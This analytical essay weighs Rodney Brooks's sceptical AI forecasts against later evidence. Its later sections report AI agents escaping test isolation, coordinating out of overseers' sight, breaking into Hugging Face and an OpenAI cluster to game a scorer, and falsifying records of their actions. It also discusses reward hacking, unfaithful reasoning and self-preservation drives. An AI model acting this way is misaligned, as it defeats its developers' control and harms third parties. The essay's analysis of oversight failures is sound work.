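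Brooks was adapting a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip, to Apple's new M1 processors when he asked ChatGPT how to get past a security feature. It gave detailed instructions and named the functions to call. The names looked just like Apple's, but the functions didn't exist.

His description fits the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict text, much better than it fits what developers have done since. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model trained further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The training rewarded correct answers, regardless of how they sounded. The model's score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Such a model still produces text one piece at a time, but it has learned to produce text that leads to correct answers.

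This works best when a computer can check the answer automatically. Elsewhere, models still make things up, and in 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech blamed this partly on the way developers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of guessing correctly then expects *p* points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Now suppose that the test subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from a guess is

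*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If Kalai and his colleagues are right, some of the bluffing that bothers Brooks comes from bad incentives and not from a permanent feature of language models.

Brooks's remedy is to constrain the models. He predicts that by 2036 companies will surround them with mechanisms that control what they can say and do, and will compete on those mechanisms. He told Newsweek that language models would handle the conversation while other modules, which obey strict rules, did the work. His reason, given in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the world contains a huge number of rare events, and he doesn't believe that more computing power will teach a system to deal with all of them.

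Brooks's best example is coding assistants, which he says have made real progress. A modern assistant can run the code it writes. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, the computer reports an error and the assistant tries again, so Brooks might never have seen the mistake that wasted his time. This is a good argument for checks outside the model. But he also describes these assistants as specialised language models, and many of the best are general models with tools attached. He says that boxing models in makes them better and that more training doesn't necessarily do so, but DeepSeek's result suggests that the right kind of training can make them a great deal better.

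### Is it reasoning?

"Suitcase word" was Marvin Minsky's name for a word packed with different meanings. Brooks's example is "learning", which means very different things for using chopsticks, remembering a tune, writing code and finding your way around a city. When people read that a machine has learned something, they imagine how a person would learn it. In 2017 this was badly misleading, because researchers had to prepare special data and design a new learning structure for each problem. Brooks added that a human player could adapt to a small change in the rules of a game, but a program such as AlphaGo could not.

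Language models have made the word "learn" less misleading in some ways. A model can pick up an invented word from two or three examples in a conversation and use it correctly, but this doesn't usually change the underlying network. Unless the software keeps notes, someone who corrects a chatbot today may have to correct it again tomorrow, whereas people generally expect a pupil who has learned something to remember it.

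The fiercest argument of this kind is about whether language models can reason. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their working before they answer. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well with a few discs, but by around ten they failed almost completely. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method. Sceptics took this as evidence that the models can't really reason.

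Alex Lawsen, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days. The models had to write out every move, and for large stacks the full list was too long to fit in one answer. Some models stopped early for this reason. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, they did well. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them.

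The length limit can't explain all the failures. The models could write about 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If a move takes about ten tokens, the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen discs wouldn't fit, but the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs would take only about 10,000 tokens. Many of the models still went wrong or gave up at ten discs.

Brooks's warning about suitcase words, which carry many meanings, is useful here because the two sides were testing different abilities. One is finding a method that solves the puzzle. The other is carrying out that method a thousand times without a mistake, which many intelligent people couldn't do either. Headlines such as "AI can't reason" and "AI reasons like a person" both conflate the two. Brooks himself writes in *Parallels* that language models can't reason and can only predict likely next words, which is a sweeping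 claim given how many meanings "reason" has.

### From iPods to task lengths

In the early 2000s Brooks had to raise money for more than ninety research groups at MIT. To impress sponsors with the pace of change, he showed them how quickly storage had grown in iPods that cost up to $400.

| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

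If storage had doubled every year after 2007, it would have reached 160 × 2¹⁰ gigabytes by 2017, or about 160,000. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400. Brooks's extrapolation is a little steeper than his data, in which storage doubled only four times in the five years to 2007. At that rate, the forecast for 2017 would be about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times what the top iPhone had.

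The iPod's storage stopped growing at 160 gigabytes because that was enough for nearly anyone's music. Brooks says an exponential trend can end because people don't need more or because it hits a physical limit. Chips kept improving for so long because a circuit only has to distinguish a charge from no charge, and engineers could keep shrinking the charge. In *Parallels* he estimates that they halved the current about 22 times, a reduction by a factor of about four million. A robot that lifts boxes can't shrink like that, because the boxes still weigh the same. He thinks today's robots are at most four times bigger than they need to be, so their price won't fall as the price of computing did.

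Brooks also gives an example of exponential growth that is real but far too slow. In 2001 a quantum computer found the prime factors of 15, a four-bit number, and by late 2024 the record was 35 bits. The size of the number had doubled 31 times in 23 years. Internet security relies on numbers of at least 1,024 bits, which Brooks says could take another 500 years to reach at this rate, though his own figures give about 730. Better error correction could change the rate, but nobody can predict that from the curve alone.

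The best-known exponential in AI today comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to find each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish much faster.

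| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later, METR changed its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also says that its set of tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. The trend may have continued since the spring, but METR can no longer measure it well.

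Brooks's warning applies strongly to anyone who extends this curve. METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Several later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, are close to four months. Starting from 16 hours, two more years of growth would bring the horizon to

- about 210 hours, or five working weeks, if it doubles every 196 days;
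- about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, if it doubles every four months;
- about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, if it doubles every 89 days.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Brooks holds that a robot must succeed 99.9% of the time before it is ready for real use, and that reaching that level takes at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration. He adds another ten years for each further nine, as in 99.99%. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task. If so, a model with a horizon of *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). With a horizon of 16 hours, it would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 83 seconds. This estimate is rough, and software agents can often check their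 work and try again, which a robot can't do after dropping a glass.

Still, the iPod isn't a very good comparison, because people stopped wanting more storage for music, but there is no obvious length of task beyond which a company would stop wanting AI to do more. More likely limits are the cost of computing and the supply of electricity, chips and data. Brooks's warning also gives no way to tell which trends are about to end. Moore's law, which he contrasts with the iPod, lasted for fifty years by his own account, and anyone who dismissed it as exponentialism in 1975 would have been wrong for decades. In 2004 Brooks published an article, "The Other Exponentials", about the many technologies besides chips that were improving extremely fast.

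### Was deep learning an isolated event?

In 2017, Brooks had another reason to expect a slowdown. He wrote that deep learning's success had been thirty years in the making and was "an isolated event". He thought there might be others, but that no law determined how often they would occur.

Three months later he predicted AI's next big thing, which implied another such event fairly soon. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes him saying that it would come "certainly by 2027". Language models arrived by that date, but they extended deep learning, so deep learning's success was not isolated. Developers applied the same basic method to translation, images, protein structures, conversation and programming in little more than a decade.

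Researchers even found something like a law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. If *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computing, then approximately

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times as much (2²⁰). The law made progress much more predictable than Brooks expected and gave companies a reason to build bigger models. But it also supports his warning about exponentials, because steady improvement depended on a huge increase in spending. The law also describes how well models predict text, and can't be used to tell which useful abilities a given loss will bring.

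Broader measures also look more like continuous progress than a single jump. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 this autumn.

Brooks now describes the history differently. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted in August 2026, he traces language models back through the deep networks of 2012 to the artificial neurons of 1960 and 1943. He says that once a technology works in the laboratory, a gold rush often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. That describes the years since 2012 much better than "an isolated event" does.

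### Old factories and fast chatbots

The last error Brooks describes is overestimating how quickly inventions spread. He admits that websites can add features almost hourly, because an extra copy of a program costs next to nothing, but hardware changes much more slowly. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers that it bought in 1962 or earlier, and in 2017 it expected to keep them until at least 2040. Most factories, including new ones, run on programmable logic controllers, computers introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays. Technicians still program them as if they were networks of relays. Before anyone can rewire a factory to change how it works, consultants spend weeks finding out what is already there. One manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

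Programs can be slow to spread too. Brooks told Newsweek that the internet was supposed to move to a new system of addresses between 2001 and 2003, but more than half of its traffic still used the old one in 2024. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own research. In 1985 he and two French researchers independently worked out how a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had visited before. Small errors build up as the robot moves, and returning to a known place shows how large they have become. The idea took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and his warehouse robots now rely on it.

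These examples fall under Brooks's four time scales. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration. Hype can build in months. Brooks noticed that advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses in 2026, when there had been none in mid-2025. Deployment at scale typically takes at least twenty years for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years, as it did with electricity in the home and container shipping.

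If deployment means wide use, ChatGPT doesn't fit the twenty-year figure. It appeared in November 2022, and by October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. People already had phones and web browsers, so they didn't have to buy or install anything. Brooks's example of software that spread slowly is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. It reached billions of phones only after other programmers had rewritten it as Linux and manufacturers had built devices around it.

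Companies have moved more slowly than individuals. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok discuss Census Bureau figures that put the share of US firms using AI at 18%, then 22% eight months later. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would take nearly ten years to reach 80%. This estimate may be too pessimistic because adoption usually speeds up in the middle, but the figures may also overstate how much firms use AI, since a firm can count as a user when a few employees draft letters with a chatbot.

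Firms take even longer to reorganise their work around AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software development is the best place to look for an effect, because programmers took up AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Some of the gap arises because coding is only part of the work of producing a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%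 of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. Faster coding doesn't shorten the time spent deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree, and more releases don't create more customers.

AI has shown little sign yet of reshaping the economy as a whole, though it may already have affected some workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A reader of *Parallels* had told Brooks that companies were already laying people off because of AI agents and seemed quite pleased with the results. Such layoffs are compatible with Brooks's long time scales, because some people can lose their jobs decades before a technology transforms the whole economy.

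Another reader asked Brooks about his time scales, suggesting that the cycles were getting shorter and that generative AI might need ten years where earlier inventions had needed twenty to fifty. A reply, evidently from Brooks, accused the reader of wanting to live in a special time and said there was no reason to think this time was different. But there is some evidence for the reader's view. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, which supports Brooks, but had adopted the newer ones faster.

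## Brooks's case against malevolent and runaway AI

Brooks is just as sceptical of forecasts that AI will turn on people. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and that November Brooks answered with an essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the website Robohub republished. "I say, relax. Chill", he wrote. He thought many of those raising the alarm worked in technology but not in AI, and had mistaken rapid progress in one part of the field for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. The fear reminded him of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted and starts killing them.

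### What a malevolent machine would need

According to Brooks, a machine that succeeded in harming people on purpose would need four things:

- intent, meaning goals or wants of its own;
- a direct understanding of the world;
- dexterous hands "and/or other tools" that could out-manipulate people;
- an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them.

He thought each of the last three would be much harder to achieve than landing a winged aircraft on a branch. Birds do this constantly, but engineers managed it only after more than a century of powered flight. Faster computers helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Similarly, Brooks didn't expect more computing power alone to produce a machine with intentions. He thought that would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

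Brooks's main example was the Roomba, which he considered perhaps the most wilful robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the air flow, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep recognises people as a special kind of thing. Baxter, a factory robot from his next company, stopped when it bumped into someone, but could not connect the person in its way with the person who trained it. In 2014 Brooks forecast that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. He later said in a video, quoted by The Robot Report, that AI systems lacked even an insect's intentionality.

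Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that deep learning could recognize pictures of cats but couldn't help a machine work out that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, or what would follow if something it had learned were false. Current chatbots answer such questions easily. He also said that nobody was really trying to connect a system like IBM's Watson to a robot, because the difficulties were enormous. Google and Physical Intelligence have since built robots based on much the same idea.

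The argument has a sensible structure. If malevolent AI needs all four things, the absence of any one rules it out, so Brooks's conclusion could hold even if he were wrong about the other three. But the argument doesn't cover runaway AI that causes harm without meaning to.

### A forecast of centuries

Brooks supported his timetable with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, and the experts' predictions were no different from other people's. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", and then told everybody to relax.

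Sotala pointed out that these two statements don't fit together. If nobody knows, he wrote, human-level AI might come soon or take a long time, and we shouldn't be confident either way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, quoted him in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015). MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who knows that every attempt at powered flight has failed. That person has good reason to doubt that aeroplanes are coming soon, but no reason to say they are centuries away, and the Wright brothers flew 53 years later. MIRI conceded that AI researchers might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

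A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a record of failure proves. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will also fail to happen in the next *m* years is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2014 AI had been a named field for 58 years. Under this rule, the chance of another 30 years without human-level AI would be 59/89, or 66%, and the chance of another 300 years without it would be 59/359, or 16%. The rule is crude, and Brooks had much other evidence, including how limited his own robots were. But the past failures alone give little reason to relax, because they would still leave about a one-in-three chance of success by 2044.

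MIRI also thought Brooks was arguing against the wrong person. His remarks about computing power work against Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, but Bostrom, who had set off the debate, was much less sure. In a 2013 survey of highly cited AI researchers, the median answers gave a 10% chance that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to later dates.

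### Is early research a waste of time?

Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". But even if he was right about when human-level AI will arrive, it wouldn't follow that safety research should wait. MIRI observed that learning human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version was 250 years away. If AI will arrive in *T* years and making it safe takes *S* years of work, the work has to start within *T* − *S* years. In MIRI's example, *T* − *S* is −50, so the work should have started 50 years ago. Waiting is safe only if *T* is clearly larger than *S*, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

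Brooks could reply that *S* is not fixed. Research on a machine that nobody knows how to build is likely to be slow and may concern the wrong machine. An engineer could have done a lot for the safety of jet airliners in 1950 but very little in 1850. Some people on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, agreed with part of this. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter called safety research "probably mostly premature". Another said that much of it, though not all, would have to wait until it was clearer which kind of AI would succeed.

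Both were partly right. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoning machines, and hardly any of that work has been used in language models. In January 2024 it said it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. But in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published an early form of the training on human preferences that helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT five years later. Early research seems to have been most useful when researchers could test it on a system that already existed, which is close to Brooks's advice about robots.

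### Harm without malice

MIRI's most important objection was that Bostrom had never predicted an evil machine. A system can do great damage if it is very good at reaching a goal that its designers have specified badly. MIRI quoted a reply to Brooks and others in which Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made this argument. Russell wrote that if a system's goal depends on only some of the things it controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values.

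Suppose a machine manages 100 hectares of land and its goal is to grow as much wheat as possible. If *w* is the area of wheat and *t* the area of woodland, then *w* + *t* = 100. The harvest always rises with *w*, so the best plan sets *w* to 100 and *t* to zero. The machine would do this without any hostility to trees, because its goal doesn't include them. Its owners might then give woodland a little weight by having the machine maximise √*w* + 0.1√*t*. It would keep about one hectare of trees, which is probably less than they wanted.

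That machine would be a nuisance, but its owners could switch it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a more capable machine might prevent this. A machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, so a good enough planner will tend to protect itself. Money, energy and computers are also useful for almost any goal. Bostrom wrote that even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself.

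Even simple programs can do harm without malice. In 2012 faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes by efficiently doing something its programmers had not intended.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He thought people who feared AI were projecting the psychology of dominant males onto it. MIRI agreed that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's ultimate goals, but replied that machines with very different goals may still need the same resources to reach them.

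The goal-based argument shows that a machine could be dangerous without intending harm, but this removes only intent from Brooks's list of requirements. A machine indifferent to people would still have to defeat their efforts to stop it, which would presumably require some understanding of the world and of people, and some way to act. Brooks could therefore accept everything Russell says and still think the danger is centuries away.

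### Software instead of hands

In July 2026, software with no body did serious damage to a company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs in which a language model takes a long series of actions by itself. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around these restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

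OpenAI gave three outside researchers (two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research) access to the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

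PBS reported that Anthropic and Meta had problems with their agents similar to OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Brooks's doubts about robot hands have held up well, but his 2014 list allowed for "other tools", and access to a computer network turned out to be a very effective one. A machine would still need robots or human helpers to seize a power station and keep it running, but not to break into the station's computers.

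The attack also bears on Brooks's requirement that the machine understand the world, because the agents acted on a false assumption. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out their code by cheating. They assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they kept looking for a way to fool the scorer and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort added nothing to their scores.

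Brooks was right that such systems can badly misunderstand their situation. But he took this as a reason to be confident that they couldn't do much harm, and in July the misunderstanding helped cause the attack.

### Did the agents mean harm?

Wijk and colleagues describe a motive that sounds much more like Russell's account than like a film villain's. Most of the agents involved had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. They joined because it might help them cheat, and because they generally tended to help the other agents. At least 20% of the agents sampled were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not to deceive people.

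This behaviour was much more purposeful than a Roomba's. The agents divided up the work, pursued plans over several days, and sometimes gave up their own chance of a passing score to get information for the others. That is a big change from 2014, when Brooks wrote that deep learning couldn't give a machine "any overarching goals". The behaviour still wasn't malevolent, because the agents showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

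Other experts think even this description concedes too much. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says the models have no autonomy or intent, and that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation for the "swarm" of agents "relatively mundane". Brooks could also say that somebody left a powerful tool running without proper containment.

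Khlaaf may well be right that better engineering would have stopped the agents. OpenAI had also deliberately given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. But Russell's argument would lead us to expect that such agents need containment. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and the containment has to be just as strong whether or not we call what drove them "intent".

The investigators could not fully establish the agents' motives. They had six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week of activity, so their findings don't cover the earlier incidents in training or the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analyzed only those that had used the message board, so it is hard to say why the others didn't join in. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some of the record, though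 only on a small scale.

Another, more basic difficulty is that the evidence about motive comes largely from the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, which may not give the real cause of the action. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change its answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

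OpenAI's own explanation puts more weight on training. Its researchers reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model tried to cheat by probing the surrounding system more often as the run went on. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things later. If so, the agents acted as they did because their developers had specified a goal badly, and a motive of the kind Brooks had in mind adds little to the explanation.

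### Understanding people well enough to outwit them

Brooks forecast in 2018 that before 2050 no robot would understand people the way a six-year-old does. In mid-2026 he still listed that forecast as open. If outwitting people takes that kind of understanding, malevolent AI is at least a generation away.

Persuasion is the part of this ability that researchers have measured best. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed, but the donations make it harder to argue that participants only said they had changed their minds.

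*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from the same institute and university, helps to explain how a machine might do this. Researchers had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models and measured their agreement with a statement before and after. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and apparent facts. Extra training for persuasion made them up to 51% more effective, but tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

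That suggests a machine can influence people without the deep understanding Brooks thought it would need. A canvasser may read a stranger's face and guess what they care about, but a language model can answer every objection with a relevant argument and never gets tired.

Outwitting people takes more than persuasion, however. Persuading someone to give a few pounds to charity does not outwit them in the way a prisoner outwits a guard by talking him out of his keys. Someone trying to stop a machine will be suspicious, can ask colleagues for advice and can switch it off. The July agents offer little evidence on this point either. They put pressure on one another, sometimes skilfully, but they went unnoticed for days mainly because OpenAI's monitoring missed them, not because they had talked anyone into anything.

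### Would there be a warning?

Brooks added another argument in MIT Technology Review in 2017, under the heading of Hollywood scenarios. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a family has a walking, talking robot servant, yet the father still reads a printed newspaper. Brooks thought people who fear superintelligence make the same mistake as the film-makers by imagining the dangerous machine arriving in today's world. He predicted that a long series of lesser machines would come first, starting with arrogant and unpleasant ones, then annoying, grumpy and somewhat belligerent ones. People would gain experience with each kind and change both the machines and the world. There might be challenges, he said, but they would not be "sudden and unexpected".

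The history of cheating by AI systems fits this prediction quite well. About ten years ago, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game learned to go in circles hitting the same targets, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Language models later did similar things, such as finding the answers to a test on a public website. So developers had years of warning that a model under pressure to get a high score might cheat.

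They also had a more specific warning. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent leaving the first note for other agents on 12 May 2026, two months before the attack. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 5 July, the security team stepped in after agents crashed a shared system, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed several flaws and rebuilt the system, which incidentally wiped the board, and then the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

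Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of security and equally of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Brooks was right that weaker systems would misbehave first, but wrong to assume that people would learn from them in time. The July attack surprised OpenAI even though part of the company had already seen the behaviour that led to it.

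People did adjust afterwards, as he predicted. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its most important training runs and tightened its controls. These changes did not prevent a repeat. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and that the company then paused training of its most capable models.

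Approaching danger gradually also helps only if people are free to slow down. In February 2026 Russell told an audience in New Delhi that the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone. According to Fortune (2026), he said that competitors would overtake any company that stopped and that investors would remove its chief executive. The pauses since then show that his claim is too strong, at least for stops of a few weeks, but nobody yet knows whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals caught up.

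### What Brooks has said since 2023

Brooks has written a lot about language models in recent years but very little about whether they could escape control. In his January 2024 scorecard, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he likened the "hubris" of treating ChatGPT as a step towards imminent human-level AI to earlier excitement about self-driving cars. His August 2026 post on how slowly technology spreads doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face, and he doesn't seem to have commented on it elsewhere.

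Brooks's practical advice has changed, though. In 2014 he described AI as a tool, not a threat. In January 2026 he wrote that language models can't simply be "released into the wild" as they come from training. He wants to box them in, partly to avoid "dangerous" deployments as well as annoying and stupid ones. He also told Newsweek that people must always stay in the loop and keep control of machines. He is mostly concerned about models that make things up, but many people who worry about runaway AI would welcome the same advice.

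The July attack shows how difficult Brooks's remedy may be. OpenAI had tried to box its agents in, but they found ways out that its engineers had not thought of. If Brooks is right that the real work is building better boxes, then studying how AI systems escape control is useful, even if he thought otherwise in 2014.

### Could AI research run away?

The fear of runaway AI is also about growth. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, until machines left human intelligence far behind. Bostrom thinks something like this is likely soon after the first human-level AI. Brooks's point that every technology has limits doesn't rule this out, because AI could grow beyond human control long before it reached its limits.

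AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude led. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that self-improvement of this kind "is starting to happen across the industry".

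Neither company has found that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress for any sustained period. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

As with software releases, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If *f* is 26%, the factor can't exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if the AI does its share instantly. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. The calculation leaves out the help AI gives researchers with the other 74%, and it assumes that companies use AI to finish the same work sooner rather than to try many more ideas. It also treats a share of the work as a share of the time, though Anthropic's figure may not measure time.

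The same formula gives a reason to watch the trend closely. If AI did 90% of the work, the limit would be a factor of ten, and at 99% it would be a hundred, so most of the acceleration would come when people had little of the work left to do. Access to computers and the time that large experiments take may limit the pace long before then. But a slow start would look much the same whether or not a runaway was coming, and Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.
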